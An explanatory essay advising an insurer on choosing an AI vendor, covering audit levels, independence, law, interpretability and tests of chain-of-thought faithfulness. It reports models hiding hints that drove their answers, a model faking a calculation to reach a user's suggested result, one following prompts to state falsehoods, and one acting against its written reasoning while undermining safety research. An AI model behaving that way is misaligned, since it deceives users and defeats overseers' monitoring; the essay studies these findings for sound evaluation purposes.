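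AAL-4 is for cases in which auditors must assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as when verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Several teams with no ties to one another would inspect sites without warning, check the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could then determine whether a company had kept to a restriction, even if it had tried to evade it. They would still have to trust well-studied cryptography and hope that nobody had invented a new way to cheat.

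The two highest levels are out of reach mainly because an auditor would have to show that it had seen everything, which is hard when an employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The records that would prove a company's honesty also tend to contain its most valuable secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial answer because they let a company prove a statement about a model without revealing the model, but they need far too much computation for the largest systems. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure chips that hide each side's confidential material from the other, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

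### Why the auditor examines the company

A correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways in which it happens:

- The auditor examines the flagship product and misses a riskier one, such as a custom version for a single customer.
- The model stays the same, but the company changes the system prompt, a filter or the tools the model can use.
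- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not.
- The company protects its public service well and its weights badly, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

The changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 show how quickly a product's settings can change after an audit. A February audit of the underlying model could have remained accurate without revealing the bug that made Claude Code forgetful.

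The paper therefore recommends that auditors study a company's hardware and governance as well as its models. An auditor who knows who wrote a safety document, and what pressure they were under, can better judge how much to trust it. Governance changes slowly enough for a yearly or half-yearly review, but each new release should trigger its own, and a live product's behaviour needs automatic monitoring because findings about it can go out of date within days.

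All of this concerns developers. The paper does not cover companies that only build on someone else's model, except to say that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. Even a thorough audit of the developer would not include an integrator's prompts or its method of looking up policy clauses. It would also have missed the fault in the workplace chatbot that Neumann and Singh imagined, which lay in how its parts were combined. If the insurer's vendor is an integrator, the insurer therefore needs evidence about both companies.

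### When the company pays its auditor

Evaluation organisations currently rely on philanthropy and on payments from the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Paying auditors the same fee whatever they find is necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor that embarrasses a developer may not get another contract or access to the next model.

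Under the proposed safeguards, lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should declare theirs. People who move between a developer and an auditor should wait before working on matters involving their former employer. Audit firms should keep audits separate from consulting, and standard contract terms should make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor.

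Another safeguard is a cap on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. Other professions often set the cap at 10% or 15% of annual fees. That would be hard to meet in an industry with so few leading companies, since an auditor with six clients paying equal fees would receive about 17% from each.

Under more radical proposals, the developer would not pay its auditor directly. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. So could a regulator that collects a levy, or the businesses that use the models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool their money in a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. This would make auditors less dependent on any one client, but the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so the auditors' independence would depend heavily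 on who ran the fund. Brundage and colleagues do not endorse a particular payment scheme, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but for AAL-3 they require someone other than the audited company to pay.

### What vendors usually show instead

Few vendors can offer the insurer an audit of this kind. Most will offer one of three other documents.

A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on a company's internal controls. It always covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity". A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The insurer should want a Type 2 report because it will be sending the vendor medical details. Such a report might confirm that former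 employees promptly lose access to customer data.

A SOC 2 report does not establish how often the model invents a policy exclusion. Even its processing integrity criteria cover only controls over how a system handles data, so a favourable opinion does not mean that the model's letters are true. Brundage and colleagues note that conventional security audits such as these are mature and common, while outside review of AI-specific risks, such as theft of weights or attacks that manipulate a model, is far less developed.

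With an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a certification body attests that an organisation has a system for managing AI responsibly and follows it, within the scope stated on the certificate. The standard, which dates from 2023, has requirements that include policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, and regular reviews. It sets no maximum error rate, so a vendor whose model often misquotes policies could still hold the certificate. The insurer should check that the scope includes the product it is buying, then ask to see that product's risk assessment, which is likely to be more informative than the certificate.

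A red-team summary is the only one of these documents that describes the model's behaviour. Red-teamers try to make a model do things it should not, and a vendor that hires them may share a short account of the results. The summary covers the attacks that particular people tried on one version for a limited time, and how often they succeeded. The results depend heavily on the attackers' skill, yet Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes do not name the outside testers. A summary also does not show how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it. The insurer's staff will not be trying to trick the model into citing a false exclusion, so a model could resist every attack and still be unreliable at routine letters.

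Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a newer product that tries to join the two approaches. The American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) jointly offer a SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and has an interest in the market's growth, but quarterly tests of a finished product are closer to what the insurer needs than a certificate for management is. She also advises buyers to find out whether the assessor helped design the controls it assessed, which applies equally to all the older documents.

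### Who assesses developers, and on what terms

Brundage and colleagues estimate that at most a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety testing of the leading models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The US government has a smaller counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both government bodies have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Among other evaluators, SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well safeguards withstand attacks.

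These bodies mostly work by invitation. Developers negotiate a separate, confidential contract for each evaluation and can influence its timing, its scope and what the evaluator may publish. OpenAI is unusual in having released excerpts from its agreements. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to them. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

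Independent audits now have a published standard, AEF-1. It is the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations, including METR, RAND, Transluce and AVERI, founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and any limits on access or publication. Evaluators must declare conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and their pay must not depend on the result. They must also be free to choose their measures and methods.

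AEF-1 sets conditions for a fair test but does not set a pass mark for the model. The insurer can still ask any vendor that mentions independent testing whether the evaluation met AEF-1 and, if not, which part it failed. Governments are also trying to raise standards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July.

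### What the law requires

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have independent assessors evaluate their highest-risk models, including after release. They have to do this only as far as they can find qualified assessors, which is a large exception. The Code also calls for assessors to have appropriate access but does not explain what that means in practice. At the start of 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

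The two best-known US state AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires an independent audit, as the law firm Cooley (2026) confirms. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois went further in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The auditor's report must describe its methods, the information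 reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The developer makes the redactions, though it must generally describe and justify them. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full text.

The insurer will still learn little about appeal letters from the Illinois audit. It tests whether a company complied with the act's rules on catastrophic risk, which means incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Companies write their own safety frameworks under the act, so a developer could also pass by following a weak one. The audit may help the insurer judge the vendor's character, because a developer that ignores its own rules on catastrophic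 risk is unlikely to be more careful about insurance correspondence.

The federal government has so far relied on promises. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, but that the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Desai complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

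### Cost, leaks, scarce auditors and box-ticking

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for large developers. For a developer at the Illinois revenue threshold, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue. The same bill could ruin a small developer or an integrator, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon products because of it. They hope that automation will lower prices and that buyers will accept lower assurance levels where less is at stake. The insurer could hardly commission such an audit just to choose a letter-writing tool, so it depends on developers to commission one for all their customers.

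Developers also worry about leaks. A thief could steal weights and training methods from an auditor with access to them, and an auditor that works for several rivals could pass ideas between them. Companies already manage similar risks when they let a potential buyer examine their books, for example by confining the most sensitive papers to a small team in a sealed-off workspace. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises and take no notes. These measures should be enough for the documents and interviews in AAL-2, but the risk grows as access deepens, and the authors treat it as one of the main obstacles to AAL-3.

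The shortage of auditors is more serious. Malackowski and Malackowski write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the act "describes a profession that does not exist". The profession has no licence, register or board to discipline bad auditors. Accounting firms know how to audit an organisation and can hire technical experts, but they still have to work that expertise into an auditing method that meets professional standards. The evaluation labs know the models well but often have research ties to the developers. The act bans only financial interests, so some of those ties may be lawful. Both writers helped found an AI assurance company, which stands to gain from a new profession, but the small size of the evaluation groups supports their claim.

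One response to the shortage of auditors is to have a lead auditor take responsibility for the audit and hire specialists for the skills it lacks. Another is to train academic researchers who already have many of the technical skills. States have also begun to create the institutions that auditing needs. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California has passed laws to develop audit standards and to bar unregistered firms from auditing AI, and that Virginia is studying a licensing scheme. These steps will not produce many experienced auditors soon. In Europe, the shortage weakens the duty to be assessed, because a developer that cannot find a qualified assessor is excused.

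The last objection is that audits will turn into box-ticking. Once companies know what auditors check, they can prepare for the checks and neglect everything else. Brundage and colleagues respond that auditors should be free to change their tests and follow up surprises. They also say that a nonprofit with government-approved standards should audit the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the accountants who audit listed American companies. These measures would help with lazy auditors, but even an honest auditor with complete access can reach a wrong conclusion if its tests are poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*,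 adds that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Audits also may not answer the insurer's questions about individual outputs. An AAL-2 report could establish that a developer tests its models honestly and follows its own rules. But a member who has lost an appeal will want to know why the letter gave the reason it did, and none of the four levels requires anyone to explain a particular output.

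## The case for requiring explanations, and whether vendors can give them

The advisers who would rule out any vendor that cannot explain its model's letters argue partly from fairness. An insurer that refuses to cover a patient's treatment owes her the real reasons, because she needs them to spot a mistake or decide whether to keep appealing. A false reason can be worse than none, because if the letter cites an exclusion that played no part in the refusal, she may spend weeks gathering evidence on the wrong point.

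Explanations also have a practical use, because a buyer who knows why a model errs can predict its next error. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for reading x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images and described the x-ray machine, not what the scan showed. An accuracy score would not have revealed this, but a hospital that knew about it could expect errors as soon as it bought new machines. Likewise, if the insurer learned that a model invents exclusions when the reviewer's notes are very short, it could ask for longer notes or check those letters by hand.

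### Legal duties to give reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, US lenders that turn down an application have long had to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. They cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

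A lender that scores people with a model it cannot explain will struggle to meet that standard. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei gives mortgage lending as an example of a field where the law keeps opaque models out. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he was describing a market his own company could not fully enter.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it need not explain the model's internal workings. The high-risk uses include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but probably not a private insurer's letters about refused claims. The EU is phasing in its rules on high-risk systems, so a European buyer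 needs to check when the right applies to its own use.

The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Rudin complained that it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or true to the model. The EU's Court of Justice partly settled this in 2025, when it held that a customer whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit check could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

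All these duties fall on the organisation that makes the decision, which then has to get what it needs from its vendor. The insurer is in a better position than a lender with an automated score, because a member of its staff decides each appeal. The "specific reasons" that ERISA requires are therefore that person's reasons, and the model only has to report them correctly. The insurer loses this advantage if busy reviewers read the model's draft first and then sign it, because the reasons then come from the model and the insurer needs to know how they arose.

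### Choosing a model simple enough to read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

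- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

A judge can apply these rules in seconds and see what they leave out, such as the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves that out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one.

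Many companies prefer to keep the complicated model and explain it with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and readers cannot tell which ones.

A model that accurately imitates another model's predictions may still rely on different information. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin argues that this did not follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the predictions of a model that does not use it.

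Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions the law should ban any black-box model when a readable one performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version that puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the black box, and predicts that such a rule would almost never allow one. Her milder proposal would only require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

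Her evidence is strongest for data that fits in a table with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. A list of rules can't write a clear letter about an unusual appeal, but the insurer can still apply the milder proposal by comparing each vendor's model with a template that puts the reviewer's reason and the relevant policy clause into fixed wording. Anyone can trace every word of the template's letters to its source. If members understand those letters as well as they understand the model's, the insurer has little reason to buy a model that nobody can explain.

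### Five things that vendors offer as explanations

If the insurer does want a language model, a vendor may offer any of five things as an explanation. They answer different questions.

| Offered as an explanation | How the vendor produces it | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input scores | Software estimates how much each part of the input affected the output | Which words or facts was the output sensitive to? |
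| Stated reasons | A user asks the model, after it has answered, why it gave that answer | What would be a plausible justification? |
| Internal analysis | Researchers trace the computations inside the model that led to the output | What process produced the output? |
| Written reasoning | The model writes out its working before it answers, and the vendor shows all of it or a summary | What text did the model generate on the way to the answer? |
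| Log | Ordinary software records what went into the model, what came out and each step between | What did the model receive, and what did the product do? |

All of these except the log can be unfaithful. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually caused the output. A model's written reasoning is faithful if its steps match the process the model used, which is roughly how *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines the term. An explanation can be unfaithful even when the answer is correct, and a faithful explanation can reveal that a decision was made for a bad reason.

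Input scores are often shown as highlighting. In an appeal, the software might highlight the words "experimental treatment" in the policy. The insurer would know that the words mattered, but not whether the model had read them as an exclusion or as an exception to one. Rudin shows how little highlighting can reveal with a picture of a dog. The areas highlighted were meant to explain why the picture showed a Siberian husky, but they looked essentially the same as those meant to explain why it showed a flute.

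Another version of this idea describes the smallest change that would have reversed the result, such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt". Rudin finds this inadequate too, partly because the smallest change differs from person to person and partly because it ignores circumstances outside the data. But unlike highlighting, this kind of explanation contains a claim that someone can test by changing the debt and rerunning the model.

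Stated reasons are the easiest explanations to produce and the easiest to mistake for an account of how a model reached its answer. A model asked why it said something generates its reply like any other text, without looking up a record of its earlier computation. Other instructions the model has been given can also affect that reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 followed system prompts asking for false statements more often than other recent Claude models did when the harm seemed low. An integrator that tells its product to sound confident and reassuring could therefore change the reason a customer reads.

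### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's stated reason with the computation inside it. The researchers work at Anthropic and used Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. They asked it to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

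The computation they traced was different. It followed two paths at once:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It treated the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and arrived at something near 92.
- The other path dealt only with the last digits. The model had in effect memorised a table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. Neither path carried a 1.

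According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to describe addition in separate ways. Training adjusted its weights until it produced correct sums, and an odd method of adding emerged. It learned to describe addition from text in which people explain the school method.

The stated reason was harmless here, since the sum was right and the school method is valid. But if the model began to get sums wrong, an engineer who believed its explanation would look for a fault in the carrying, a step the model never performed. This is a serious problem for advisers who want explanations to predict errors, because a stated reason can mislead them about where errors come from.

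Tracing a computation like this takes considerable work. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers first train a more readable substitute with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. They run a prompt through the substitute and draw a graph of which features influenced which. Where the substitute's behaviour differs from the original's, they correct for the difference with error terms that nobody can interpret. Then they cut the graph down to its most important parts and group related features by hand.

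The graph is still only a hypothesis about the real model, so the last step is to test it by changing the model's internal activity. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Based on the graph, it seemed to have first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a stated reason, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change and then confirmed it by experiment.

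### How often tracing works

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes, and they say that even those capture only a small part of what the model was doing. The success rate was reported in March 2025 for a small model, and a comparable figure for a 2026 model is hard to find. A vendor that offers this kind of analysis should give its own success rate.

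The method also has a gap that would matter for appeal letters. It takes as given the part of the model that moves information from one place in the text to another. It can show what the model did with a policy clause, but it often cannot show why the model picked that clause instead of the one below it, which is what the insurer would most want to know.

Developers still use internal analysis, mainly to look for worrying patterns across many conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos 5.2 treated situations as tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or more, which meant that the internal evidence connected the model's recognition of a test to something it then did. cheema complains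 that Anthropic says almost nothing about how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. The technique can help a developer detect a general tendency, but it doesn't explain one letter to a customer.

In 2025 Amodei bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, like an MRI scan for AI. He said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations, so he has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Yet he opposed legally requiring such scans for the time being, because it was unclear what a law should ask for. Anthropic's introduction to the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. Buyers therefore could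 not reasonably make a full internal explanation a condition of purchase.

### Testing written reasoning with planted hints

Researchers call written reasoning a chain of thought. It looks like a record of the decision, and it has a better claim to be one than a reason composed afterwards, since the model uses the text as it works towards its answer. But the text can leave out whatever tipped the balance. Researchers can test for this without looking inside the model:

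1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

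If a hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 25 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. The other 75 explanations justify the answer some other way, even though the hint apparently produced it.

The best-known version of this test is Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. It added six kinds of hint to questions from two benchmarks, MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Some hints were innocent, such as a user's opinion or the model's own supposed earlier answer. Others amounted to cheating, such as leaked grading code. Young (2026) reports the paper's main results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they exploited them more but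 acknowledged this less than 2% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hint, also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a buyer should not take length as a sign of candour.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning did not match how it reached its answer. They gave the model a problem that required it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by five, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8, but it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. With an easy calculation, the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested.

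This should worry the insurer, because its own task is similar. It would tell the model that a reviewer has refused the appeal and ask for a letter giving reasons. If the reviewer's notes lack detail, the model could work backwards from the refusal to a clause that would justify it.

### What the newer tests found

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and ran the models 41,832 times. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. On average the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. Two models of the same size, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

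These rates are weak evidence of progress, even though they are much higher than the ones from 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on Young's test and 39% on the earlier one. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge, another AI model, accepted more kinds of response as acknowledgements. Changing only the judging method moved the rate for the same Qwen3.5-27B outputs from 68.3% to 98.9%.

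The results by type of hint are more useful to the insurer:

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledges it |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's data | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models most often acknowledged hints that looked like cheating, such as leaked grading code, and least often acknowledged ordinary social ones. The insurer's original refusal and the doctor's opinion that usually accompanies it in an appeal file are hints of the social kind. The model's written reasoning is therefore least reliable about the influences present in the insurer's everyday cases.

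Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer users see. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, while the final answer mentioned it in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. A member would receive only the letter, so a good score for the hidden reasoning would be little help to her.

A later experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. According to *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, all of them still sometimes followed wrong hints. The models with public weights acknowledged the hints most often. OpenAI's models got worse. GPT-5 was fairly faithful, but the newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them.

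All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap was an artefact, because a model that answers correctly after a correct hint may have solved the problem without using the hint. Removing questions that a model sometimes got right without help shrank the median gap to 19 points, but the gap did not disappear for any model. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So a buyer that tests a vendor's explanations only with misleading information will probably overestimate how faithful they are the rest of the time.

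The Redwood experiment also contradicted Anthropic's claim, made in several system cards, that hint tests no longer worked because recent Claude models had largely stopped using the hints. The models used them less than before, but still quite often. An Anthropic researcher had pointed out the mistake. One weakness of the experiment is that an AI system carried out most of it under one person's direction. Another is that it could not reproduce the 2025 results for DeepSeek-R1. The person in charge was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

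Outsiders cannot run the test properly on many of the newest models, because OpenAI, Google and, for its recent models, Anthropic show customers only a summary of the reasoning. A summary can omit an acknowledgement that was in the original, or make muddled reasoning look clear. The original reasoning may also be becoming less informative. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports on a narrow test in which models continued an attempt to undermine safety research. Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour departed from its written reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% and 8% for two earlier models.

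*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions, without the planted hints that can fairly be criticized as artificial. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions but argues differently each time. Reasoning models did better than others but still had the problem.

Written reasoning is still useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it can help people catch bad behaviour even if it is not a perfect record. A reviewer who reads "the policy doesn't mention this, but it is probably excluded" in the reasoning can catch the error before the letter goes out. But reasoning that shows no such problems doesn't prove that the letter is sound.

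### What a buyer can require now

The most dependable of the five offerings is the log, because ordinary software writes it and the model has no say in what it contains. For each letter, the insurer should require a record of:

- the exact model version and settings
- every instruction the model received, including the integrator's
- the policy passages and reviewer's notes that the product sent to the model
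- any searches or other steps the product took
- the model's original text, and what filters or staff changed afterwards

The log has to store the original text, because running the same request again may produce a different letter. It will also contain medical details, so the insurer may prefer to keep the log on its own systems.

A log records the input a model received, but not how the model used it, and a clause drafted for US federal contracts states that a log is not an explanation. If the product sent the model six clauses and the letter cites the fourth, the log cannot show why. It can still settle the most important factual question, which is whether the model received the clause that the letter cites. If that clause appears nowhere in the log, the model made it up or reproduced it from training, and the letter should not go out in either case.

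The insurer or the vendor can recover part of what the log lacks by testing which changes to a file alter the letter. They could take 100 old appeals, make altered copies of each file and compare the resulting letters. If the tester deletes the clause that justified the refusal, the letter should stop citing it. If the tester changes the reviewer's reason, the letter should change to match. Changing only the member's name or the order of the documents should leave the reason in the letter the same. The tester should also run each unaltered file several times to find out how much the letters vary anyway.

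These tests show what the model's letters depend on, but not how the model works internally. The insurer's own staff can run them with black-box access. The tests cover only the changes someone thought to try, and someone has to repeat them whenever the model or the system prompt changes.

If the product also offers explanations, through a "why?" button or a display of the model's reasoning, the vendor should state how faithful they are. A percentage alone is not enough, because the insurer also needs to know which version the vendor tested, what kinds of hint it planted, how many answers changed, who or what judged the explanations, and whether the judge read the full reasoning, a summary or the text that customers see. The vendor's tests should include correct hints as well as misleading ones.

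The vendor could run such a test on appeals by adding a remark from a colleague that suggests the wrong exclusion. Suppose the remark changes the reason in 30 letters out of 100, and the product's explanation mentions the remark in 12 of those 30. The faithfulness rate is 40%. The insurer should worry at least as much about the 30 letters, since a stray remark should not have changed any of them. The insurer also needs the counts, because a vendor could report a rate of 100% based on only two changed letters.

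Few vendors are likely to have such a result for a product that writes insurance letters. If a vendor has none, the insurer can still buy the model, but it should switch off the explanation feature and take the reasons in each letter from the reviewer's notes. Advisers who care more about whether the letters are accurate than about why would gladly accept that arrangement. Those who want explanations could accept it too, as long as a person actually decides each appeal and writes down why before the model drafts anything.

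## The case for judging vendors by measured performance

Advisers who favour measured performance would have both vendors draft letters for several hundred old appeals. They would then count the mistakes and choose the vendor that made fewer. They would still read the model cards and audit reports, but mainly for ideas about what to test.

Advocates of judging vendors by measured performance find their best precedent in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. But some treatments with a convincing rationale have turned out to be harmful. Surgeons used to perform drastic mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, and clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. About half of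 the drugs that enter the last stage of trials fail there, even though each had a plausible rationale.

On this view, insisting on explanations can hurt people. Suppose the insurer sends 20,000 letters a year. One vendor's model gives the wrong reason in 2% of them and nobody can explain how it works, while a more readable system gets 4% wrong. If the insurer chose the readable system, 400 more members a year would be given a wrong reason for their refusal. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) notes that several authors have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a possible "lethal prejudice". Evidence that a model's explanations can be false even when its answers are right also supports this view. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly but gave a false account of how it had done so, and a buyer who needed only the sum would have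 been right to ignore the account.

A more capable model may also fail less often. A model that can keep track of a 90-page policy will probably misread fewer clauses than one that can't. This is only a tendency, though. In the Redwood Research experiment on planted hints, OpenAI's newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often, so the insurer can't assume the latest model is the least likely to be misled by a stray remark in a file.

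Business writers make the same case in commercial terms. In *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, the consultant Sweeney (2026) advises buyers to agree on a baseline and written measures of success before a product goes live, and vendors to accept contracts that tie part of their pay to results. Her main success story shows how hard proof can be to get. A vision care practice she worked with cut its administrative overhead by 35% within 60 days, but it trained its staff while introducing the software, so nobody can tell how much the software contributed.

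Hatherley and colleagues reply that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret. An accurate tool does little good if staff don't trust it enough to use it. The insurer's reviewers may likewise distrust a letter they can't trace to a policy clause, and such a letter also takes longer to check.

The comparison with medicine has limits too. A drug's molecule stays the same from year to year, whereas Anthropic changed Claude Code three times in six weeks. Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions, and a model that is accurate at one task can be dangerous when used for another. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the hospital data, because doctors usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive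 care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger.

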